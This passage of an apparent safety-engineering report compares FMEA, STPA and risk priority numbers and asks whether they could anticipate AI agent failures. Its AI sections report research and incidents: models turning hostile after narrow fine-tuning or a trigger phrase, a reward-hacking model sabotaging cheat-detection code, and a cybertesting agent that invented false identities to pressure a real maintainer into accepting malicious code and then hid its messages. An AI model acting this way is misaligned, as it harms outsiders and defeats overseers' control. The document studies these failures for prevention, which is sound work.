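| A patient whom nobody told about a change in the aim of treatment | 1 |
| A software fault that produced an unusable treatment plan | 1 |

The manufacturer considered the software fault rare and unpredictable, but the other 12 are easier to foresee. Gilmore and Rowbottom explain that the team had mostly discussed what people might do wrong and paid less attention to what they might do late or not at all. They suspect the ratings encouraged this, because a delay or a badly informed patient is hard to score for physical harm. They suggest asking, for each step in the process, what ensures that it happens.

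Guide words such as "missing", "early" and "late" would have pointed to nearly all of these incidents, and to the omitted antibiotic doses as well. But a team can have a good prompt and still not think of the failure. Participants in the "what if" workshop on warfarin used prompts at every step, but missed more than half of what the other group found.

The missing failures were also fairly minor. None of the 38 incidents harmed a patient. Gilmore and Rowbottom added four rows after reading the reports, and the highest RPN among them was 64, compared with 400 on the original list. They also cite a study of another kind of radiotherapy, where an FMEA missed 13 of 33 incidents, again mostly minor ones. A list that misses a third of incidents may therefore miss much less than a third of the harm. But this is not guaranteed, since the rows Kornek and colleagues added from incident reports had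 RPNs about as high as the original ones.

A longer list is not necessarily more complete. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) includes several FMEAs of radiosurgery, a precisely targeted form of radiotherapy, with between 99 and 409 failure modes each. Some of the difference must come from how finely the teams divided the failures. At the English centre, "planner produces undeliverable plan" was a single row, although many mistakes could lead to such a plan. That row accounted for three of the 25 incidents the team had supposedly predicted. A team with more specific rows might have predicted fewer.

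In the two hospital comparisons and the study that Gilmore and Rowbottom cite, between 34% and 41% of incidents were not on the failure list. Lists were incomplete before AI agents, so it would be unfair to reject FMEA for agents merely because a team will miss something. But the team may miss a new kind of failure, since some failures of learned models have surprised the people who study them, whereas every nurse knows that a patient can miss a dose.

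### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a program and received an answer with an undisclosed security weakness. None of the examples were about violence, politics or the place of AI in society.

The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. It recommended dangerous acts to bored users and wrote that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. The rate was much lower on a wider set of questions, so 20% is not an estimate for ordinary use. Betley and colleagues called the effect "emergent misalignment".

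To find out what caused it, they trained other copies of the model. A copy trained on secure code behaved normally. So did a copy trained on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had requested it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. In another experiment, the examples contained insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. That model gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and almost none when it was absent.

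Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results very surprising. A company's FMEA team probably wouldn't have predicted them either. Working through the training pipeline, it could have listed "the data contain insecure code" as a failure mode and "the model writes insecure code" as its effect. That row is sensible and correct, but it would apply equally to the copy trained for the security class, which did not become hostile.

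Later studies have made the effect easier to anticipate. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They also found the effect in very small models, so it was not limited to GPT-4o.

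The most relevant study for a company with a coding agent is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks where cheating was possible. One trick was to make a program exit early so that the tests counted it as a success. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to do worse on evaluations of other kinds of misconduct. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to weaken that code 12% of the time.

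The row about the edited test has a severity of 7 because a fault could reach customers. If an agent that learns to edit tests can also learn to sabotage other work, the row's entry in the effect column is incomplete and its severity may be too low. That column describes what a failure does to the product, so it has no natural place for the possibility that training a model to make one mistake will make it more likely to make others.

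The Anthropic study also provides a control. When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. Any team can now add both the failure mode and the control to its table. Whoever discovers such an effect can spare other companies the same surprise by publishing it.

### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it was measuring how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. In each of 122 runs, a model had to find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

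AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions. In the most serious case, it tried to put malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

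According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. That is 21%, so under these conditions the failure was not rare. If each run had the same independent chance, the probability of seeing at least one such action in ten trial runs would be:

1 − (34/43)¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Even so, AISI could probably have discovered the failure with a few closely watched runs on a simulated internet, but nobody had thought to look for it there before giving the agents access to the real internet.

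People disagree about how predictable the agents' attacks on real targets were. AISI wrote that the behaviour was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it was not clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. Willison wrote this after the event, when it is easier to see what was likely. But AISI also reports that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In FMEA terms, AISI may have identified roughly the right failure mode but relied on an outdated occurrence rating.

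### The cause in the row

During the test, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. An analyst might conclude that the agent had made an honest mistake about whether the maintainer was real, and recommend better information as the control. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this control would have worked.

The researchers, who work at AISI, took the agent's summary of its progress from just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the internet, so that its actions could not cause harm. Separately, they asked the model directly whether the attack was within the rules and whether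 it would hurt anyone.

After about four additions, the model correctly answered the direct questions more than half the time, saying that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers then inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

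Better information would therefore have been a poor control. An explicit prohibition would have been much better, though still imperfect. A team that had listed the right failure with the wrong cause could have spent its effort on the wrong remedy. Järviniemi and colleagues ran the experiment on seven models, and six of them frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they stated that an attack would harm real people.

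Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for its claim that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. An FMEA team might have guessed that an agent could confuse a real person with a simulated one, but it would have been much harder to guess that the errors would consistently favour finishing the task.

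### How specific a row has to be

Whether a careful team could have listed these failures depends on the level of detail:

| Level of detail | Training on insecure code | The July 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Training changes behaviour outside the trained task | The agent acts outside the scope of the test |
| Intermediate | The model writes insecure code when nobody has asked for it | The agent attacks a real target on the internet |
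| Specific | The model writes that AI should enslave humans | The agent invents supporters to get malicious code into a stranger's project |

A team could have written the broad and intermediate rows in both columns, but it would have needed extraordinary foresight or a lot of luck to write the specific ones.

For the July test, the intermediate row would have been enough. It covers everything Mythos 5 did to the software project, whatever the method, and the obvious control would have been to let the agents download tools from approved sites and block the rest of the internet. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and could have applied them here without anticipating the use of false identities.

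The intermediate row for insecure code does not help in the same way, because the hostile answers are not a kind of insecure code. They fall only under the broad row, which could refer to almost any behaviour. A company could respond by testing the model's general conduct after every round of training, including on subjects the training did not touch. Such testing is a good idea and might well have exposed the hostile answers, but the company would still not know which questions to ask. A model trained to behave differently when a certain phrase appears would pass the tests unless they happened to contain that phrase.

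Ordinary mistakes in setting up a test are much easier to list. Anthropic has described other security tests in which a misconfiguration connected Claude to the open internet, even though Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without access. An engineer who asks how a network setting could be wrong will quickly find this one.

### Estimating what is still missing

A team can estimate how often the failures it has missed will occur, even though it cannot know which ones they are. The mathematician I. J. Good published a method for doing this in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's. Biologists have since used it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they have not yet seen.

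The team sorts its recorded failures into types and counts the types that have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is:

P(next failure is of a new type) ≈ *n*₁ / *N*

Here *n*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and *N* is the total number of failures. Suppose a company has recorded 200 failures of its coding agent, and six types have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next failure is of a new type is about 6/200, or 3%.

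To see why this works, suppose a team had seen all but one of the 200 failures. The missing failure would be of a new type in six of the 200 possible cases, because six of the failures are the only ones of their type. If the next failure comes from the same source as the others, the chance that it is of a new type should also be about 6 in 200, or 3%.

The estimate also gives a value for *u*, the combined rate of unobserved failure modes in the reliability growth formula. If the 200 failures occurred in 10,000 tasks, *u* is about 6/10,000. In the next 100,000 tasks, the company should expect about 60 failures of types that are not in its table today. But six is such a small count that it could easily have been three or ten by chance, which would have made the estimate 1.5% or 5%.

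The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type depends heavily on how the team defines a type. In the lung radiotherapy reports, two types outside the list occurred once each, the communication error and the software fault. Five failure modes accounted for 18 of the 25 incidents that were on the list. Gilmore and Rowbottom do not say how the other seven were distributed, so these could add anything from zero to seven types seen once. The estimate is therefore between 2/38 and 9/38, or roughly 5% to 24%. If each of the six delays counts as a separate type, the range becomes 21% to 39%. A team that files everything under a few guide words will get an estimate of zero, and one that treats every failure as unique will get 100%.

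The team should therefore decide on its categories before it starts counting, preferably defining each one so that a single control deals with every failure in it. The counts will also miss any failures that reviewers don't recognise. If reviewers never recognise code that works only for the tested inputs, that failure mode will not appear in *N* or *n*₁, however common it is.

The method assumes that the next failure will arise in the same way as the recorded ones. That assumption is reasonable for an agent whose model, tools and tasks stay the same. After retraining, the old records come from a different model, and the 3% no longer applies. A company that retrains its agent every month has only a month's failures to work with, unless it can show that the old and new versions fail in similar ways. AISI's experience is a warning, since its judgement about internet access rested on earlier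 generations of models.

The estimate also doesn't measure severity. The 3% could be badly named files or deleted databases, and the calculation would be the same. A team could count severe failures separately, but it will usually have too few of them for a reliable estimate. If it has seen only one, the formula gives a 100% chance that the next will be of a new type, which only means that one failure is not enough to learn from.

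### Unknown scenarios on the road

Car engineers have a standard, ISO 21448, for dangers they have not yet discovered. Published in 2022, it concerns the "safety of the intended functionality" and applies when a vehicle does something dangerous although no part has failed. For example, an automatic braking system might fail to detect a white lorry against a bright sky because its camera cannot distinguish the two. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying too much on an automatic system.

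Engineers who follow the standard divide driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers start with the known hazardous scenarios in area 2. They analyse the conditions that trigger the dangerous behaviour, then improve the function or restrict where drivers can use it, and test the result. An FMEA can help with this work. To find the hazardous scenarios in area 3, which nobody has written down, they need methods such as long drives on varied public roads or simulations with randomly combined conditions. Each hazardous scenario they discover moves to area 2.

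Engineers cannot empty area 3, so the standard requires them to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low. To do so, they set a criterion for acceptable risk in advance and work out how much testing is needed to confirm that they meet it. They also keep watching for new hazards once the vehicles are on sale.

The amount of testing can be very large. If a hazardous failure has probability *p* in each task, the number of independent tasks *m* that gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

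*m* ≈ 3 / *p*

To be 95% confident that unknown hazardous failures affect fewer than one task in 100,000, a company would have to observe its coding agent on about 300,000 tasks without finding such a failure. The tasks would have to resemble real use, and someone would have to be able to recognise a hazardous failure. This calculation is more useful than Good–Turing when no failures have occurred, but less useful once some have.

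The approach suits an AI agent in one important respect, because it allows for undiscovered failures and a company does not have to pretend that its list is complete. But it works better for a braking system than for an agent with open access to the internet, because a braking system can go wrong in only a few ways. It can brake when it should not, fail to brake when it should, or brake at the wrong time or with the wrong force. The main unknown is which road conditions will cause these errors, and engineers can discover more of those conditions by driving.

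An agent with internet access can respond to the same conditions in an enormous number of ways. AISI had planned the scenario in which Mythos 5 faced a difficult task in a simulated network, but did not expect what it did there. To shrink the unknown area to something closer to a braking system's, a company would have to limit what the agent can do, for instance by removing its access to outside services before testing. Testers would then have fewer kinds of action to explore, but the agent would be less useful for work that needs those services.

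## Does system-theoretic analysis find what failure analysis misses?

Supporters of STPA say FMEA overlooks dangers that arise while every part is working. Engineers can test this by analysing one system with both methods and checking what only one of them finds.

Many of the early comparisons favoured STPA, but the people who made them had usually helped to develop it. They used STPA on a Japanese cargo spacecraft and found every cause of loss that fault trees and FMEA had found, and some others. For a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, they found 19 safety requirements missing from the official analysis. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues reviewed this work and made their own comparison in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017).

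### A car that brakes by itself

They chose a system that warns a driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. Sulaman, a researcher at Lund University, had already analysed it with STPA. Beer, a testing consultant who had worked on safety-critical systems, did the FMEA from the same documents without seeing Sulaman's results. They later estimated that the two analyses took about the same time.

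Beer listed 21 hazards using FMEA, and Sulaman listed 22 using STPA. According to the paper, 13 hazards were on both lists, nine came only from STPA and eight came only from FMEA. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the methods give similar results. They also found no support for the claim that FMEA cannot identify software errors, since both lists contained many of them.

In three of the hazards that only Sulaman found, the car brakes when it doesn't need to. Beer's table mostly covers functions that fail or give wrong values. STPA requires the analyst to ask whether giving a command could be dangerous, which leads directly to unneeded braking. But the guide word "unwanted" would have led Beer to this hazard too, so the difference may come from the prompts rather than the theory behind them. The hazards that only Beer found include a manual brake that does not take over from the automatic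 one and an attacker who impersonates a sensor.

The causes STPA identified would be more useful to an engineer. For most signals, Sulaman considered whether they might be missing or late, while many of Beer's rows give the cause only as a software defect.

The counts are less reliable than they look. Two of Sulaman's hazards were broad enough to match two of Beer's each, so the 13 shared hazards on Beer's list correspond to only 11 on Sulaman's. That leaves 11 hazards unique to STPA, not nine. Some of the matches are also doubtful. The comparison matches Beer's failed warning display with a warning that stops too soon, but counts a warning that never appears as unique to STPA. It also counts "erroneous radar and camera" as unique to FMEA, but wrong input from the system that contains the radar and camera as unique to STPA. The two lists probably had more in common than the paper reports.

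### An experiment with students

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees on train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time, after two hours of training in the method. The students did not know what the researchers expected to find.

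At the end of each session, the group agreed on a list of safety requirements for the software. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner then calculated what they called recall:

recall = requirements reported with one method / requirements reported with all three methods

| Method | Mean recall | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 88 minutes |

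The differences in recall were statistically significant. But recall normally means the share of all true items that were found, and nobody knew the true list of requirements here. The three figures also add up to exactly 1, when they would exceed 1 if a requirement found with two methods had counted only once in the total. Either the groups never found the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the researchers counted shared requirements more than once.

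The experiment therefore shows that students wrote more requirements with STPA, but not that they found any that FMEA missed. If the groups reported 44 requirements with STPA and 33 with FMEA, the 44 could include all 33 or none of them. The methods were much closer in the share of requirement types they covered, at 0.70 for STPA and 0.63 for FMEA.

Some of the advantage also came from extra time. On average, the students' share of requirements was 36% larger with STPA than with FMEA, but they took 23% longer, so they produced only about 10% more per hour. The students produced only three lists with each method, and engineers with years of practice in either might get quite different results.

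Where analysts start can affect what they find. Sulaman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that compared FMEA with misuse cases, a method in which analysts begin with what a user does and ask how it could go wrong. Misuse cases were better for failures in the user's interaction with the system, and FMEA was better for failures in its inner workings.

### Nuclear plants

The Electric Power Research Institute compared six approaches to analysing digital controls. Its researchers told the 2014 meeting on reactor safety that engineers had to combine several methods because no single one was enough, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's minutes. They named four main methods: event trees (diagrams of what could follow from an initial fault), functional FMEA, component FMEA and STPA.

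In *Assessment of Hazard Analysis Methods for Nuclear Power Cyber Security*, Turner, Wheeler and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, examined the institute's methods for use against cyberattacks. They judge that component FMEA handles single failures better than most other methods but does not capture complex interactions or the timing of events. STPA handles interactions well, including how people respond, but working through every command in a complex system is tedious. They suggest using STPA to find the components that matter and then doing an FMEA on those alone. That could save a lot of work, provided STPA does not miss an important component.

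The institute also ran a blind test. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides on STPA, describes it as a test of which of several methods could identify an accident. The system was a steam-driven turbine that pumps cooling water into a reactor in an emergency. In a real event, the turbine's controls had operated incorrectly although no component had failed.

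Thomas reports in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* that STPA identified the problem. One dangerous command in the analysis was to further open the valve feeding the turbine when the turbine was already running too fast. A possible reason for this command was that the controller's enable signal came at the wrong time.

This is good evidence that STPA can reveal an accident in which nothing breaks, since analysts who already know what happened can easily convince themselves that their method would have found it. But Thomas lists 14 specific causes for this one command, including an enabling signal that comes too early or too late and several faults in other sensors. A list that long would have matched many different events. Thomas also gives no results for the other methods. A functional FMEA that applied "early" and "late" to the enabling signal might have found the same problem.

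### Forty failure modes at Loviisa

In *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Koivisto (2025) checked STPA against existing analyses of a backup system at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. The system adds water to a pool of spent nuclear fuel if the normal cooling fails. The plant's engineers had an FMEA with 40 failure modes for 27 components, and a separate human reliability study had identified four operator errors. Koivisto found that STPA could identify all of them.

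STPA gave a fuller picture of human error. The plant's existing model uses a single event with a single probability for an operator who does not recognise the need for the system or fails to operate it. Koivisto's scenarios describe particular mistakes, such as connecting the pump to an empty tank because the instructions are wrong. In another scenario, the operator connects the pump correctly, but there is air in the pipe. Nobody can reach the air release valve during a severe accident, so the pump breaks.

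Koivisto still concluded that STPA offered little benefit for the extra time it took, and that FMEA was probably more effective for single failures. In discussions with Koivisto, nuclear industry experts said the most useful part of STPA was the control diagram, which brings information from many documents into one picture. Koivisto points out that the system is simple and has almost no automatic control, so it was a poor test of STPA's strengths.

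The result also depends on what counts as recovering a failure mode. Koivisto notes that an analyst can word STPA scenarios to include the failure of a single device, and that the number of scenarios depends on how readily the analyst combines similar causes. An analyst who knows that a valve can stick closed can easily write a scenario in which it does. Sulaman worked without Beer's list and missed eight of the 21 hazards on it.

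### Five ways to treat the wrong patient

In *A system safety approach for tomographic treatment*, Yamaguchi and Thomas did an STPA of a radiotherapy machine whose radiation source rotates around the patient. They compared it with an FMEA published earlier by a team of physicists and radiation oncologists. They identified 99 unsafe control actions with the STPA and wrote ten causal scenarios. They concluded that STPA can identify a larger set of causal scenarios than FMEA.

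The clearest example is treatment of the wrong patient. The FMEA team had listed this failure and gave its cause as "lack of attention". Yamaguchi and Thomas wrote five scenarios for it:

- The patient answers to a similar name, or the intercom connects to the wrong room.
- The patient cannot hear the question or does not speak the operator's language.
- Nobody tells the operator about a late change to the schedule.
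- The operator assumes that a colleague has already checked the patient's identity.
- The intercom is broken.

These causes are much more useful than "lack of attention", which suggests only that staff should be more careful. From them, Yamaguchi and Thomas could propose that the machine stay locked until somebody scans the patient's wristband and it matches the treatment file. But the FMEA team had also found the failure. It had described the cause badly, and nothing in FMEA prevents a team from listing five causes in one row of the worksheet.

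The two analyses also had different scopes. The FMEA covered the steps of planning and giving treatment and concentrated on human error, while the STPA included the machine's software and hardware, so it is unsurprising that the STPA covered more kinds of cause. The size of the FMEA is unclear, since Yamaguchi and Thomas report 104 failure modes in one place and 74 in another. They say an earlier comparison on a different radiotherapy machine also favoured STPA, but Thomas helped develop the method, and Leveson helped direct their study.

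### Separating the method from the analyst

None of these comparisons can fully separate the method from the people who used it:

| Comparison | Who did the analyses | Same scope? | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulaman and colleagues | One person for each method | Yes | About equal, by rough estimate |
| Abdulkhaleq and Wagner | Three groups of students, who used each method once | Yes | Measured |
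| Koivisto | One person for STPA, compared with the plant's existing analyses | Yes | Longer for STPA, without figures |
| Yamaguchi and Thomas | Two researchers for STPA, compared with a clinical team's FMEA | No | Not reported |

The researchers often preferred one method as well. Even Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, who took the most care to avoid bias, belonged to a group where a student was developing software for STPA.

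Analysts using the same method can find very different failures. The two English hospital teams that used FMEA on the same antibiotics shared only about a third of their failure modes. If one team had used STPA instead, a researcher might have attributed the whole difference to the method.

The same problem affects the popular conclusion that engineers should use both methods. Sulaman and Beer together found 30 hazards, about 40% more than either found alone, and their paper says the methods complemented each other well. But the two hospital teams, which both used FMEA, together found roughly 66% more failure modes than either alone. Since a second list nearly always adds something, researchers would need to compare a second method with a second team using the first method to show that the second method is worth having.

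It is also hard to tell which list is better without knowing what can really go wrong. An analyst can lengthen a list by splitting one hazard into several or by adding hazards that will never occur. Sulaman and colleagues define an effective method as one that finds many relevant hazards and few irrelevant ones, but they had no independent way to judge relevance. They suggest that experienced analysts could compile a benchmark list for future studies. Such a list would help with brakes, but for a learned system it would omit the failures that even experts don't anticipate.

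Current evidence suggests STPA is better at explaining how a known failure could happen, particularly when people are involved. There is much weaker evidence that it finds hazards a good functional FMEA would miss.

### From control systems to AI agents

All of these systems were conventional machines or control systems, not AI agents. Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to the development of text-to-image models in 2023, so engineers can use both on a learned system. But a text-to-image model does not change a company's code or delete its data, as an AI agent can. Mylius, and Carlucci and colleagues, analysed AI agents with STPA but did not do an FMEA of the same agent for comparison.

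The results from brakes and pumps may not apply to agents. FMEA did well at Loviisa because engineers know how valves and pumps fail. Turner and colleagues say it can also handle digital components if their failure modes are well understood, but a trained model's are not. STPA could also lose part of its advantage. An analyst can ask a radiotherapy operator why somebody might start treating the wrong patient, and the operator will probably know, but nobody can explain as reliably why a coding agent might edit a test.

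I still expect STPA to do better on failures of supervision, such as a stop command that comes too late, because the control diagram makes analysts look at the supervisors, but this is an untested guess.

### A fair test

A company with a coding agent could run such a test. Suppose it keeps one version of the agent, with the same tools and permissions, for six months. It recruits eight teams with similar skills and randomly assigns four to FMEA and four to STPA. An expert in each method trains the teams that will use it. Every team gets the same documents, the same access to the agent and 80 hours. The teams also need equal access to AI assistants, since a language model can quickly write hundreds of scenarios.

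The FMEA teams should apply guide words to functions and include the people who supervise the agent in their analysis. If they only listed components, the comparison would unfairly favor STPA.

For each entry, a team writes down the control it would recommend. It then gives its list to somebody outside the company, who keeps it sealed for the six months so that nobody can reword an entry after an incident to make it look like a correct prediction. But if the company never sees the warnings, customers may suffer a failure that a team predicted. Letting the company act on a warning may prevent the failure, but then the team gets no credit for predicting it.

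To reduce this problem, the company can keep its usual safeguards and count attempts as well as harm. If the agent tries to delete a database and a permission stops it, the attempt tests the lists just as well as a deletion would. The person who holds the lists could also release any warning of severe harm immediately, and the company could test for that failure on an isolated copy of the agent.

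After six months, people who have not seen the lists sort the incidents and near misses into types. An editor rewrites all the list entries in the same format to hide which method produced them, and two judges then decide separately which types each list anticipated. An entry counts only if the control listed with it would have prevented or caught the incident. Otherwise, a team could get credit for every incident by writing "the agent does something wrong."

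Each list then gets a score:

score = Σ *wᵢhᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the severity weight of incident type *i*, and *hᵢ* is 1 if the list includes it and 0 if not. Suppose there are 40 minor types with a weight of 1 and two severe types with a weight of 20. A list that includes 20 minor types and one severe type scores 40/80, or 50%. A list that includes 30 minor types and neither severe one scores 30/80, or 37.5%, although it includes more of the incident types. The company should choose the weights before anyone opens the lists.

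Eight teams could reveal only a large difference between the methods. If the scores of teams using the same method have a standard deviation of *s*, and each method has *k* teams, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

standard error = *s* × √(2/*k*)

With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and four teams per method, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 7 points. The averages would have to differ by about 17 points for statistical significance at the usual 5% level. With 16 teams per method, a difference of about 7 points would be enough, but the test would take 2,560 hours of analysis.

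The same lists could show whether the methods complement each other. Researchers would combine each FMEA list with each STPA list, then compare these mixed pairs with pairs of lists from the same method. Every pair represents the same 160 hours of work, so if the mixed pairs included clearly more of the failures that later occurred, that would be a good reason to use both methods.

Six months may be too short for the rarest failures to occur, so an entry that matches no incident is not necessarily a false alarm, and the judges should not subtract points for it. The company could test those entries on the isolated copy, where it can create the conditions each team described.

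## Can severity, occurrence and detection be combined into one number?

However a company lists possible failures, it has to decide which to deal with first. FMEA teams traditionally rank them by the risk priority number (RPN), which is the product of the severity, occurrence and detection ratings. Engineers have criticised this calculation for at least 25 years. Their main objection, which is hard to answer, is that these ratings can't be meaningfully multiplied.

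### Why the product has no fixed meaning

Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, explains that addition needs equal steps, so that going from 1 to 2 is the same change as going from 8 to 9, and that multiplication also needs a true zero. Celsius temperatures have equal steps but no true zero, so one day can be ten degrees warmer than another, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. FMEA ratings have neither because they are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but the scale doesn't show how much worse.

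Suppose one failure is rated 9, 2 and 3 for severity, occurrence and detection, and another is rated 4, 4 and 4. Their RPNs are 54 and 64, so the second ranks higher. Now suppose the team relabels severity level 9 as 20 and level 4 as 5, without changing the order or definitions of its severity levels. The RPNs become 20 × 2 × 3 = 120 and 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, so the first failure now ranks higher, although neither failure has changed.

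The order depends on a ratio. The first failure has the higher RPN only if:

severity of first / severity of second > (4 × 4) / (2 × 3) ≈ 2.67

With the old labels the ratio is 9/4 = 2.25, and with the new ones it is 20/5 = 4. So the team needs to know whether the first failure is more than 2.67 times as bad as the second. *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) reproduces a severity scale on which level 4 is a minor nuisance for the customer and level 9 is a potentially hazardous effect. Most people would presumably call the potentially hazardous effect much more than 2.67 times as bad. If so, the original RPNs put the two failures in the wrong order.

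Some comparisons do survive relabelling. If one failure is at least as high as another on all three scales, its RPN will be at least as high whatever the labels. There are 1,000 possible combinations of ratings, and the share of pairs that a team can order in this way is:

(55³ − 1,000) / (1,000 × 999 / 2) ≈ 0.33

Here 55 is the number of ways to choose two ratings on one scale so that the first is no higher than the second. Subtracting 1,000 removes pairs of failures with identical ratings. For the other two thirds of pairs, a team could put either failure first by relabelling a scale.

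### Gaps, duplicates and uneven steps

*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), which Bowles first presented at a conference in 2003, also criticises the RPN for gaps in its scale, identical values for very different failures, and uneven sensitivity to small changes.

The RPN runs from 1 to 1,000 but can take only 120 different values. Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019) point out in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* that 88% of the range is empty. The highest value below 1,000 is 900, and the next is 810. These gaps could mislead a manager who reads the RPN as a score out of 1,000, but they do no harm to a ranking, which uses only the order.

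Duplicates are a more serious problem. As many as 24 combinations can share one RPN. Wheeler uses the example of 360, which 15 combinations produce. One of them (10, 9, 4) is a car fault that endangers people without warning, affects about one vehicle in three, and has a moderately high chance of being caught during design. Another (4, 9, 10) is a flaw in the car's fit and finish that is just as common but impossible to catch during design. A team that followed the RPN would treat the two as equally urgent.

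The steps are uneven because the three ratings are multiplied. One more point of severity adds 64 to the RPN if occurrence and detection are both 8, but only 1 if they are both 1. As a result, severity counts least when a failure is rare and easy to catch, however terrible it would be. A failure rated 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection has an RPN of 40, while one rated 2, 5 and 5 has an RPN of 50. At a hospital, the first failure might be an agent deleting patients' medication records, and the second an agent giving files confusing names.

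### When the ratings should be added

Braband (2004), in *Definition and Analysis of a New Risk Priority Number Concept*, proposed an improved number based on a model of risk. As Ciani and colleagues explain, it adds the three ratings. To see when this is right, suppose that every step on every scale multiplies the risk by the same factor *b*. Then, apart from a constant:

risk = b^S × b^O × b^D = b^(S + O + D)

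Ranking failures by risk is then the same as ranking them by the sum of their ratings. A failure rated 10, 5, 2 has a sum of 17, and one rated 5, 5, 5 has 15. If each step doubles the risk, the first failure has four times the risk of the second. But their RPNs are 100 and 125, which rank them in the opposite order.

Ciani and colleagues report that the international FMEA standard, IEC 60812, has since 2018 included the sum of the three ratings for use with logarithmic scales, where each step multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. The sum takes every value from 3 to 30, and raising any rating by one point always raises the sum by one. They consider duplicates the main drawback, since up to 75 combinations share one sum. But if each step does multiply the quantity by the same factor, those 75 combinations carry the same risk and should tie.

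The harder requirement is to make the scales logarithmic. A team can do this for money ($100, $1,000, $10,000) and for frequency (once in 10,000 tasks, once in 1,000), but not for a scale whose levels are "slight", "minor" and "moderate". Levels defined by numbers may not be logarithmic either. In *MIL-STD-1629A*, the Pentagon's 1980 standard, an "occasional" failure mode accounts for between 1% and 10% of an item's total probability of failure, and a "reasonably probable" one for between 10% and 20%. The first level spans a factor of ten and the second a factor of two, so numbering them 3 and 4 and adding those numbers to the other scores would distort the result.

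Each step must also stand for the same multiple on every scale, or the scales must be weighted. If a step in severity means ten times the harm and a step in occurrence means twice the frequency, severity needs a weight of log 10 / log 2, or about 3.3, relative to occurrence. Carnegie Mellon University's *Risk Priority Number* (2014), a set of training slides that uses weapon systems as an example, includes a weighted sum as one option.

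### Severity first

Wheeler recommends that teams write the ratings side by side as a code instead of doing arithmetic on them. On five-point scales, a failure with severity 5, occurrence 2 and detection 3 becomes 523. Sorting the codes from highest to lowest ranks failures by severity, breaking ties by occurrence and then by detection. Each of the 125 combinations has its own code, and relabelling cannot change the order.

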